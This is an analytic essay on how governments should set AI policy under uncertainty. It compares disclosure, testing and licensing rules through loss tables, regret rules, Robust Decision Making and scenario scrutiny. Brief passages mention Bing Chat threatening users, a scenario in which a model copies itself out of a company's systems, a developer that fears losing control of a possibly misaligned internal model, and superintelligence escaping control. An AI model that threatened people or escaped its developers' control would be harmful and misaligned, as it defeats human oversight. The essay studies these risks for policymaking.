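Casper and colleagues start from the premise that the existing evidence is biased, and they give six reasons. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Some harms are harder to measure than others, and many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness turned out mostly to track a model's general capability. Unprecedented failures leave no record before they happen. AI researchers come largely from a few countries and may overlook problems elsewhere, such as caste discrimination in India. A study of 100 influential AI papers found far more emphasis on performance than on users' rights. Finally, the companies that regulation would affect carry out or pay for much of the research.

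The point about unprecedented failures is the strongest. For example, the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. At 95 percent confidence, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 percent, so the record that reassured the engineers was very weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

All six biases are said to make AI look safer than it is, but there are also biases in the other direction. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about human extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Both kinds of bias could be real, since measurements of existing products may understate the harm while forecasts of catastrophe overstate it.

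The second premise is that much of the missing evidence will appear only if the law requires it. Lawyers commonly warn companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may show the document to a jury. A company that follows this advice will have little to disclose even if it later wants to be open. Requiring every developer to document dangers removes the advantage of leaving them unwritten.

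The third premise is that rules for producing evidence impose little burden. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

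"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 rules that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks. Governments would set up AI institutes, and developers would register frontier models, assess their risks, pay for independent assessments, and document their security, their computing power and their procedures for shutting a model down. Other rules cover incident reports, labels on AI-generated content and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place and five in part. The United Kingdom had one, its AI institute. None of the seven jurisdictions in the paper let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors.

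Some of these rules demand more than the label "process" suggests. Registering a model takes an afternoon, but an independent assessment takes skilled people and access to the model, and may delay a release. Courts that compare companies' documents would gradually set a standard of care, which limits what developers can do even without a statute to that effect. Casper and colleagues respond to the worry about creeping regulation by arguing that policymakers would add restrictions only if the information persuaded them to. That is a fair answer about later legislation, but it doesn't address what courts would do under the 15 rules themselves.

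Both camps want disclosure now and accept that restrictive rules need more evidence than disclosure does. They differ over compute thresholds, which apply a rule to models trained with more than a stated amount of computation. Bommasani's group warns against relying on them entirely, because computation is a poor measure of danger. Casper and colleagues reply that there may be no better measure until governments can evaluate models well, and that a mistake would mean some unnecessary paperwork. That seems right for registration, but it would not be right for licensing, where a poor measure could keep a harmless model off the market.

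### Does the tobacco analogy hold?

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries facing regulation over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change all called for more research as a way to delay it. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence" against smoking. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues print these quotes beside one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress objected to a California AI bill's "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks", and invite readers to guess which is which.

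It is hard to tell when a call for more evidence is justified, but that shows only that people can misuse the argument. The same argument can be wrong about cigarettes and right about something else, so an adviser has to compare the circumstances of tobacco and frontier AI to learn anything from the analogy.

The control of evidence is similar. Fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change while their internal reports anticipated severe harm, and AI developers likewise know things about their models that nobody outside can check. The funding is similar too. A large majority of computer science academics in one study had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken money from them. Five of the 17 authors of the 2024 article had business interests in AI that the article did not disclose, including a vice-president of Meta. (The 2025 version does list such interests.)

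When the tobacco industry called for more research, scientists had already documented the harm, and the industry was denying their findings. There is no comparable finding on catastrophic AI risk, and experts with no stake in the AI industry disagree with one another. Climate change and the ozone hole are closer parallels, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone could detect it, and their predictions prompted others to look. But those scientists had physical theories to work from, and nobody has an equivalent for AI.

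The companies' behaviour doesn't fit the tobacco comparison well either. Anthropic publishes long reports on how its product might cause a catastrophe, which tobacco firms did not do, although an AI company may have commercial reasons for sounding responsible. The list of precedents also contains only cases in which delay was a mistake. A fair count would include scares that came to nothing, where people who asked for evidence saved everyone the expense of acting.

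The analogy gives good support to rules that make companies reveal what they know, but almost no support to the claim that the catastrophic risks are real. It fits much better for harms that are already well documented, such as fraud with cloned voices, and a company that asks for more research on those harms deserves some suspicion.

### Inductive risk

For decades, philosophers of science have doubted that the strength of the evidence and the stakes are separate questions, though both camps talk as if they were. Their argument concerns inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis.

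*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) makes the classic argument that how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. No evidence ever completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. People should want to be very sure before they accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but they can accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound on much weaker evidence. Anyone who says "the evidence is sufficient" has therefore already weighed how bad a mistake would be, perhaps without noticing.

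One objection is that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do about it. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) defends this view with the example of a polio vaccine. Suppose tests make it fairly probable that a batch contains no live virus. That might be enough to justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children. The hypothesis is the same whoever gets the vaccine, so there is no single level of probability at which a scientist ought to accept it.

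Rudner had anticipated the objection that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He replied that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. The reply is clever but does little to weaken the objection, because a scientist can report a probability tentatively, with a range, and let somebody else decide how to act on it. The International AI Safety Report similarly makes no recommendations and leaves those decisions to others.

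Douglas (2000) gives a better reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She shows that the weighing starts long before anyone has a probability to report. Her main case is a study, published by Dow Chemical scientists in 1978, of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Regulators relied on it heavily. Pathologists later re-examined the same rat liver slides twice.

| Dose of dioxin (nanograms per kilogram per day) | Rats with liver tumours, 1978 reading | 1980 reading, for the US environmental regulator | 1990 reading, for the paper industry |
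|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

Pathologists evaluated the same rats more than once, and only the judgement about what counted as a tumour changed. In 1990, seven pathologists could not agree on the borderline slides and settled them by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its regulation. Calling every doubtful slide harmless will miss some real tumours and may expose the public to more poison, while calling every doubtful slide a tumour will raise false alarms and may make industry pay for needless controls. Douglas argues that the pathologists should consider those consequences, because nobody later in the process will see the slides.

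AI testers face the same choice when a model does something ambiguous and they must decide whether to count it as misconduct. A minister who receives only the final percentage relies on that decision without knowing about it. Jeffrey's division of labour is still worth aiming at, but it works only if testers also report how many cases were borderline and how they classified them.

On Douglas's account, values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but they may never count as evidence. A pathologist who sees a tumour because she wants stricter rules is doing bad science. Running a bigger study can reduce both false positives and false negatives, but it is expensive. A two-year cancer study with 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s.

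### The precautionary principle

People often confuse inductive risk with the precautionary principle. Inductive risk concerns both kinds of error, acting on a false alarm and failing to act on a real danger, so it can justify demanding more evidence of harm as easily as less. The precautionary principle, by contrast, favours protection when the evidence is in doubt.

The precautionary principle comes in weaker and stronger versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak one, under which a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, by a group of scientists, officials and activists, is stronger. It calls for precautions even when nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

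*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) makes the standard objection to the strong version of the principle. Regulation and inaction both create risks, so the principle forbids every option. A government following it would have to block a frontier AI model that might help an attacker, but would also have to leave the model available because hospitals and software engineers might need it for defence. Sunstein argues that people think the principle gives an answer only because they are looking at one of the risks.

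Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes the objection to the principle as a dilemma. The weak version is trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before acting, and the strong version contradicts itself. Some defenders reply that the principle should apply only to threats that meet a minimum standard of evidence. This reply fails whenever the evidence that the precaution has harmful side effects meets the same standard. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts the principle to cases where the odds are unknown, the precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and imposes almost no burden, and every alternative might lead to catastrophe. But in such cases nearly any sensible rule would lead to the same decision. Mandatory disclosure of AI risks does not qualify because, although it imposes little burden, it is not sure to prevent a catastrophe.

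Steel's reply to the charge that the precautionary principle contradicts itself relies on proportionality, the idea that the response should match the risk. The principle must be stated so that it doesn't also rule out the precaution it recommends, and governments should prefer the cheaper precautions among those that pass this test. This removes the contradiction, but how much the principle then helps depends on the facts. If releasing a model could plausibly lead to a catastrophe, and restricting models could just as plausibly lead to one, the principle recommends neither until someone finds better evidence about one of those risks.

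The weak version of the precautionary principle, as worded in the Rio Declaration, rules out only a demand for full certainty before acting. That isn't quite trivial in AI policy, where people sometimes treat the absence of proof as a reason to do nothing. But Bommasani's group asks for a high standard of evidence rather than full certainty, and the Rio wording doesn't rule that out.

### Working out the threshold

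If the right amount of evidence depends on how bad each possible error would be, it should be possible to calculate that amount. The invented example from the first section has all the necessary figures. Let *p* be the chance of fast progress, and suppose the legislature thinks the tests are equally likely to be sound or poor.

With no new rule, the loss is 100 in a fast future and 0 in a slow one, so the expected loss is 100*p*. With testing and disclosure, the loss in a fast future is 30 or 70 depending on the tests, which averages 50, and the loss in a slow future is 5. The expected loss is therefore 50*p* + 5(1 − *p*). Testing is better when

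50*p* + 5(1 − *p*) < 100*p*,

which simplifies to 5 < 55*p*. The legislature should require testing if the chance of fast progress is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. It can think that fast progress is quite unlikely and still have good reason to act.

Suppose testing causes a loss of 20 in the slow futures instead of 5, perhaps because the tests delay releases for months. The same calculation gives a threshold of 20/70, or about 29 percent. In general, the threshold is *C*/(*C* + *B*), where *C* is the loss the rule causes if the danger doesn't come and *B* is the loss it prevents if the danger does.

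| Choice (invented figures) | Stricter option is better if the chance of fast progress is above |
|---|---|
| Testing rather than no rule, if testing costs 5 in slow futures | 9% |
| Testing rather than no rule, if testing costs 20 in slow futures | 29% |
| Licence rather than testing, if testing costs 5 in slow futures | 62.5% |
| Licence rather than testing, if testing costs 20 in slow futures | 40% |

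Two advisers might both put the chance of fast progress at 15 percent and still give different advice. One thinks testing costs 5 and recommends it. The other thinks it costs 20 and tells the minister that the evidence isn't strong enough yet. They disagree about the cost of compliance, even though they sound as if they disagree about AI. More research on AI capabilities might never resolve this, but asking a few developers what their testing cost last year could do it in a week.

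The calculation also supports part of what each camp says. With testing at 5, a licence requires odds nearly seven times as high as the testing rule does, which is roughly what Bommasani's group means by a higher standard for highly committal policy. The low threshold for testing is what Casper and colleagues mean when they say that ignorance is no reason to postpone process rules. A government that applied the same standard of evidence to both rules would get at least one of them wrong.

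### Are there any probabilities to use?

All this assumes that somebody can roughly estimate *p*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that nobody can do this for the worst AI risks. Their fullest argument is in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which concerns human extinction caused by AI. Narayanan is also one of Bommasani's co-authors.

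Some argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid strikes, but there is no such theory of AI progress or of losing control. The third is personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

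We can't tell from a good track record whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below a floor ε, say 1 percent. Their forecasts differ only on the fraction ε of events that are rarer than the floor. On those events their scores (under the usual logarithmic rule) differ by about ε, so their average scores differ by about ε². Chance variation in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting the difference takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or 100 million when ε is 1 percent, which is more than anyone will ever make.

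"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues partly from the political premise that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government that licenses models or bans open releases owes the people it restricts a justification, and some forecasters' feeling that a harm is 3 percent likely is not enough. Funding better defences restricts nobody, so it needs less justification. The essay therefore rejects restrictions on AI development and favours policies that help whatever happens, including transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers.

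The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's standard of evidence in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It first argues that the same standard would rule out planning for dangers that everyone takes seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that analysts can sensibly estimate the risk of nuclear war. Yet skilled forecasters have disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in one, and no model settles the disagreement. The group accepts that the AI case is harder, but only by degree.

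The AI Futures Project's second point is that a poorly understood danger shouldn't be treated as though it were known to be absent. In early March 2020, some people extrapolated the growth of COVID-19 and expected a pandemic. Others thought this required too many unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread outside China as it had inside. The assumptions were indeed unproven, but the pandemic still came. One example chosen after the fact doesn't prove much, as the group partly acknowledges by mentioning the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. But the argument doesn't depend on the COVID-19 example. In the invented table, choosing no rule makes sense only if the chance of fast progress is below 9 percent, so a legislature that passes nothing without estimating that chance is still acting as if it were that low.

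A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay questioned their claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know whether a policy would raise or lower it.

Their scepticism is strongest for forecasts of extinction, which has no precedent. They accept forecasts of milestones, such as when a model will pass a given test, because forecasters can build up a record on those. The *p* in the invented example, the chance that dangerous capabilities arrive fast, is much more like a milestone. A legislature also doesn't need a precise figure. Even if its advisers disagree badly, with estimates from 15 to 50 percent, every estimate is above the threshold for testing at a cost of 5 and below the threshold for a licence.

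The AI Futures Project is less convincing about freedom. It replies that Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to stop AI from entrenching discrimination, a policy that rests on beliefs some people reject. That may show that they apply their principle inconsistently, but not that the principle is wrong. The dioxin case is a better challenge. Regulators limited how much dioxin companies could release, based on slides that expert pathologists interpreted differently. A company could reasonably have rejected any one interpretation, but the people downstream had not agreed to be exposed either. If a liberal state may limit dioxin under those conditions, reasonable disagreement alone cannot rule out limits on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the regulators at least had experimental evidence from rats.

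## Policies that hold up across different futures

In the invented example, advisers who assign quite different odds can all recommend testing without settling which of them is right. A robust policy does acceptably well across many plausible futures, though it may be best in none. Hardly anyone objects to that aim, but "acceptably well" has several meanings, so two ministers who both want a robust policy can end up with different laws.

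### Four rules for one table

The table repeats the invented losses and adds each option's regret in brackets. An option's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best available option in that future. For example, if progress is fast and the tests are poor, the licence is the best option, with a loss of 50. Testing has a loss of 70, so its regret is 20.

| Option (invented figures) | Slow, sound tests | Slow, poor tests | Fast, sound tests | Fast, poor tests | Worst loss | Largest regret |
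|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 100 (80) | 100 (50) | 100 | 80 |
| Testing and disclosure | 5 (5) | 5 (5) | 30 (10) | 70 (20) | 70 | 20 |
| Licence before release | 30 (30) | 30 (30) | 20 (0) | 50 (0) | 50 | 30 |

A legislature that has odds for the possible futures can use expected loss, the rule behind the earlier thresholds. If sound and poor tests are equally likely, testing has the lowest expected loss when the chance of fast progress is between about 9 and 62.5 percent. Expected loss uses every figure in the table, but it doesn't help people who reject the odds.

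Without odds, the legislature could choose the option whose worst loss is smallest, which is the licence, at 50. This rule is very cautious and ignores most of the table. The legislature would still choose the licence if its loss were 49 in both slow futures and the loss from testing were zero there, because neither change affects the worst losses.

Choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret doesn't require probabilities either, but it does account for the losses from a needless rule. Testing has the smallest maximum regret, at 20, compared with 30 for the licence and 80 for no rule. The licence's 30 comes from the case where there was no serious danger to prevent. Regret also excludes harm that no available option could have avoided, which seems fair to the people making the choice.

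*What Makes A Good Decision* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) defends a rule it calls robust satisficing. The decision-maker says what outcome would be good enough, then looks for the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. In a table this small, they can do this by counting the columns in which each option is good enough.

| Highest acceptable loss (invented figures) | No new rule | Testing and disclosure | Licence before release |
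|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 of 4 futures | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 20 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 30 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 50 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 70 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

A legislature that will accept only tiny losses should pass no rule, while one that will accept a loss of 50 should choose the licence. Testing is never the single best option under a limit on losses. But if the legislature limits regret to 20 instead, testing is the only option that stays within that limit in all four futures. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) note in *Tough enough* that the best-known definition of a robust strategy requires "small regret" without specifying how small. Somebody has to choose the limit, and they should do so before seeing the counts.

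The worst-loss rule and the regret rule disagree here because only the regret rule gives serious weight to the losses from an unneeded licence. Regret seems the better rule for frontier AI, where overregulation is a real possibility, but its ranking of two options can change when another option is added. Suppose we add a fourth option, a pause on frontier training, with losses of 60 in the slow futures and 5 and 10 in the fast ones. The pause is now the best option in both fast futures, so the other options' regrets there go up. The largest regret becomes 60 for testing and 40 for the licence, so under this rule the legislature should switch from testing to the licence, even if nobody would vote for the pause. An adviser who uses regret should therefore check whether the answer changes when unpopular options are added or removed.

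### A fifth future

Adding a future can also change the answer. Suppose that in a fifth future, progress is fast and a dangerous model passes its tests. Hospitals and power companies might connect it to their systems because it passed, and the government might drop other precautions. The invented losses are 100 with no rule, 125 with testing and 90 with a licence. Testing is worse than no rule here because misplaced trust does more damage than disclosure prevents. A licence also creates misplaced trust, but it still slows releases.

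The regrets in the new column are 10 for no rule, 35 for testing and 0 for the licence. The largest regret for testing rises from 20 to 35 and the largest for the licence stays at 30, so the regret rule now selects the licence. Testing would still be ahead if its loss in the fifth future were 119 instead of 125, and nobody can estimate the damage from false assurance that precisely.

Expected loss changes much less. Suppose sound tests, poor tests and false assurance are equally likely if progress is fast. Testing then has the lowest expected loss when the chance of fast progress is between about 17 and 54 percent. That range is narrower than before, but an adviser who puts the chance at 30 percent would still recommend testing. If false assurance had a one-in-a-thousand chance, the range would barely narrow. Under the regret rule, a future counts fully once it is in the table, however unlikely.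 People who use regret to avoid arguing about probabilities will have much the same argument about which futures to include.

### Robust Decision Making

A real policy could face far more than five futures, and an analyst who lists them by hand will miss some. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed Robust Decision Making around 2000 to search more widely. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that when uncertainty is deep, advice based on predictions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. Robust Decision Making uses computer models to find the futures in which a proposed policy fails, rather than to predict which future will occur.

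Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the steps with an early study by David Robalino and Lempert, who examined whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidise cleaner energy technology.

1. **Framing.** The people involved agree on their goals, the options, the uncertain facts and a model that connects them. Robalino and Lempert compared a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two. Their model simulated businesses that choose energy technologies and learn from one another's experience.
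2. **Many model runs.** Theory and data limit each uncertain input to a plausible range, which still leaves far too many combinations to run. The researchers used a search algorithm to select 1,611 varied futures, then calculated how each policy did in them and how much regret it had.
3. **Scenario discovery.** Analysts look for the conditions that separate the futures where a policy fails from those where it succeeds. They now have algorithms for this, which produce short descriptions such as "the policy fails if costs stay high and demand grows quickly". The carbon study came before those algorithms, but it narrowed the inputs to the five that mattered most.
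4. **Trade-offs.** The tax alone did best if climate damage was small and new technologies spread easily, and the combination did best otherwise. When the combination was the wrong choice it was only slightly worse than the tax, but when the tax alone was the wrong choice it was much worse.
5. **Revision.** People use the failures to design better policies, some of which change when stated evidence arrives, and then run the analysis again. Robalino and Lempert also had an algorithm search for futures that would overturn their conclusion. It found none.

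Lempert and colleagues describe the usual approach as "agree on assumptions". The parties first agree how likely each future is, and the analyst then ranks the options. If they can't agree on the odds, the options never get ranked. In Robust Decision Making, an "agree on decisions" approach, the analyst starts from the proposed policies and works out what someone would have to believe for each to be the right choice. People can then support the same policy for different reasons.

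The invented example (with its original four futures) shows how this helps. With *p* still the chance of fast progress, let *q* be the chance that the tests are poor. Testing has the lowest expected loss when

5/(75 − 40*q*) < *p* < 25/(35 + 10*q*).

If the tests are certainly sound, testing is the best choice when the chance of fast progress is between about 7 and 71 percent. If they are certainly poor, that range narrows to about 14 to 56 percent. Anyone who puts the chance between 14 and 56 percent should therefore choose testing, whatever they think of the tests. A legislator who says 20 percent and trusts the tests can vote for the same bill as one who says 50 percent and thinks the tests are useless, even though they disagree about both technical questions. A third legislator who says 80 percent should vote for the licence, regardless of any evidence about the quality of the tests.

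### RAND's sorting of policies by timeline

Sarma and colleagues sort AI policies by whether they depend on when AGI arrives. Whatever the timeline, they recommend investing in technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking capabilities, and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only on some timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AGI is close, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if it is not.

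The timing of action also varies by subject. Security measures should respond to capabilities that models have demonstrated, even before the models are sold, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Help for displaced workers can wait until the labour market shows signs of displacement, but governments have to prepare it in advance, since expanding unemployment insurance takes years of legislative and administrative work. Support for domestic AI research, computing infrastructure and training should continue regardless.

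This sorting is useful, but it tests policies only against uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. Funding domestic AI research may be sensible whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, yet it could be harmful in either case if competition between countries is a main source of danger. RAND's analysts know that experts dispute whether it is. Their phrase "regardless of timeline beliefs" does not settle that dispute, but a minister could easily take it to mean that a policy works whatever happens.

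Sarma and colleagues also discuss the common argument that governments should prepare for short timelines because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. If AGI comes late, a country that invested early in testing can still use it. But some precautions do a lot of hard-to-see harm by discouraging people from starting research or leading small firms to give up. The argument can also justify almost any amount of spending, because its supporters can always point to a worse catastrophe. It seems sound for evaluation teams and much weaker for restrictions. Testing and the licence differ in roughly this way in the slow futures of the invented table.

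Google DeepMind faces the same problem. Its *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a broad range of timelines as plausible, including very capable AGI before 2030, and concludes that developers need an "anytime" approach, meaning safety measures they could put in place if AGI came soon. This is a demanding standard of robustness because it rules out any plan that works only if the research finishes on schedule. RAND's list of preparations might not meet it, since RAND acknowledges that many of them would not be ready in time on the shortest timelines.

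### Models and exercises for AI policy

People have recommended Robust Decision Making for AI more often than they have used it. An earlier forum series, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, urged AI governance researchers to adopt simulation models, and several papers from 2026 take up parts of the idea. Nobody seems to have published a full analysis that tests a frontier AI rule across thousands of simulated futures.

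*Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) recommends exploratory modelling for policy simulations in which AI language models play the people. This means running many plausible versions and looking at how the conclusions change with the assumptions, rather than using the simulation to predict what will happen, as officials are likely to do. The advice matters more for these simulations than for older ones because a simulated citizen's fluent explanation of a decision is no more likely to be right than a column of numbers, but is much more persuasive.

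*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) starts from the premise that a government can't afford everything it would need in every AI crisis. The paper proposes choosing capabilities based on whether they are useful in many futures and whether they offer cheap protection against the worst ones. The second criterion justifies measures that would look wasteful in most futures, such as a stockpile that the government will probably never open.

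RAND has also run exercises with people. According to Girven, its team ran 52 two-hour sessions in a year, each using one of nine crisis scenarios involving AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 participants had to respond to a pandemic after the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped design. About six sessions per scenario can't show how a policy performs across thousands of futures. They are better at showing that no agency has the authority to act, or that two agencies each expect the other to act. A computer model would reveal these problems only if someone had thought to include them.

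Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies this thinking to companies' own safety policies. These specify fairly clearly when a company will hold back a model, but give little detail on what companies, cloud providers and governments should do together once prevention has failed. One neglected case is a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but can't improve itself any further, leaving everyone unsure how serious the situation is. Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios in which each organisation files its planned response, which it can do even for scenarios it thinks unlikely. Officials could then find the gaps before a crisis.

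### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends an easier test that needs no model. The person proposing a policy writes a plausible, detailed story in which the policy makes the world better. At each point, they ask what happens next and whether everyone in the story is doing what best serves their own interests. If they can't write such a story, the policy probably has a serious problem.

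The group describes several faults this can reveal. A call for "democratic, multinational development of AGI" may turn out to contain nothing beyond approval of democracy. A retraining programme may rest on a comparison with earlier technologies, even though AGI could also do the jobs people retrain for. "Beat China in an AGI race" leaves out what the winner would do next. An international agreement may depend on the assumption that countries which were racing the day before won't look for ways round it.

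The test has changed what the group thinks governments should prioritise. In a draft scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before AI systems became superhuman programmers. The writers realised that neither country could trust the other to pause without a way to check, and that much of the technology for checking did not exist. They rewrote the earlier part of the story to include a crash programme to develop it.

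The AI Futures Project also uses the test to criticise laws that would make developers liable for harm. In its story, an American company is unsure whether its most capable internal model shares its developers' aims, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. Stopping would give up the lead, but continuing might mean losing control of the model. A liability law would hardly affect that choice. The criticism is fair for this story, but liability looks irrelevant because of the story the project chose. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing models would write one in which the law matters. The project accepts this and says people can then argue about which story is more plausible.

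A detailed story also tends to seem more likely than it is, and readers can't tell which details the writer is confident about. The group therefore writes several scenarios and requires at least one good story before it will consider a policy. The test is best at finding ways a policy could fail. Someone who applied it to the invented testing rule and asked what happens after a dangerous model passes would probably have found the fifth future. The test can't show how many futures the policy holds up in, so an adviser still needs something like the loss table afterwards.

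### Resilience and restricting access

Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions based on disputed forecasts, and they also argue that restricting access to powerful models is not robust. "AI as Normal Technology", their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts the view that AI may be a technology that people and institutions keep under control with the view that it may become a superintelligence that escapes control. They hold the first view but look for robust policies, meaning ones that would still help, or at least do no harm, if they were wrong.

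Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means acting now so that society can limit the damage from later shocks. They divide resilience policies into four groups and call three of them "no regret": protecting institutions such as the free press; building capacity through research funding, transparency rules and expertise in government; and direct measures such as early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to adopt AI. The fourth group includes support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They think the policies in this group help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still promote these policies cautiously and be ready to change course. But a change of course would come too late for models already released, because nobody can recall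 a model that people have downloaded.

A "no regret" policy is one thought worth having whichever disputed claim proves right. This is a weaker standard than zero regret in the loss table, which would require a policy to be the best option in every future. Whistleblower protection and incident reports seem to meet the weaker standard, since it is hard to think of a plausible future in which they do much harm. Transparency is less certain, because a testing-and-disclosure rule could create false assurance and be worse than no rule. Helping defenders adopt AI is even less certain, because it puts AI models inside hospitals and power grids, which is useful against hackers but dangerous if the models themselves are misaligned.

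Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. They call nonproliferation brittle for three reasons. First, knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and costs keep falling, so governments would need increasingly harsh enforcement. Second, if a few companies supplied everyone, a flaw in one model would expose all the software built on it, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Third, a government that relied on restriction would have little protection left once someone leaked or copied a model.

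Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly but partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no similar physical bottleneck for AI. They would rather guard against biological attacks by checking orders of synthetic DNA and other materials.

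The same essay concedes that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. It puts the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. A delay of half a year is not a permanent defence, but it gives people time to fix a good deal of vulnerable software if they start at once.

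The objection that restrictions are brittle is convincing against a government that relies on restriction alone or plans to restrict access permanently. It is much weaker against a short delay combined with work on defences. If a model leaks, the government loses one layer of protection but keeps the others. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restrictions weaken the other layers, because fewer outsiders can study the models and officials pay less attention to defences. A ban on open-weight models would probably do this, but a delay of a few weeks before release would have a much smaller effect.

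Relying on resilience also assumes that governments will build it, and they may not. Kapoor and Narayanan say US policy on resilience has been underwhelming, partly because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Mengesha adds an economic reason, which is that everyone benefits from resilience while the burden falls on whoever has to slow down or keep spare capacity. Resilience also needs dozens of competent organisations, whereas licensing needs one competent regulator, though resilience can survive the failure of some of those organisations. Mengesha still considers prevention the more valuable investment against existential risk, and asks only whether extra effort would now achieve more if it went into responding to failures. It probably would for a government that has spent almost nothing on response.

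### Objections to looking for robust policies

Critics of the method often call the choice of scenarios arbitrary. In a forum discussion titled *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a supporter accepts the objection as fair but replies that researchers have developed ways of selecting relevant scenarios. It helps to use algorithms that search for counterexamples and to let opponents of a policy add their own futures. People still have to judge which futures are plausible. But a government that never writes down its scenarios still relies on some, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* warns that these will tend to come from whichever risk is in the news.

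A related complaint is that the models are too weak. Without a reliable theory of AI progress, running a model thousands of times may only repeat its mistakes. Supporters answer that weak models are the reason to use the method. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* gives the example of London's flood defences. Planners had to decide how to strengthen them for the next century, although climate models could not reliably predict local conditions that far ahead. They risked leaving parts of central London open to flooding if they built too low and wasting billions of pounds if they built too high. They could not wait for a better model, so they supplemented the usual analysis with methods for deep uncertainty.

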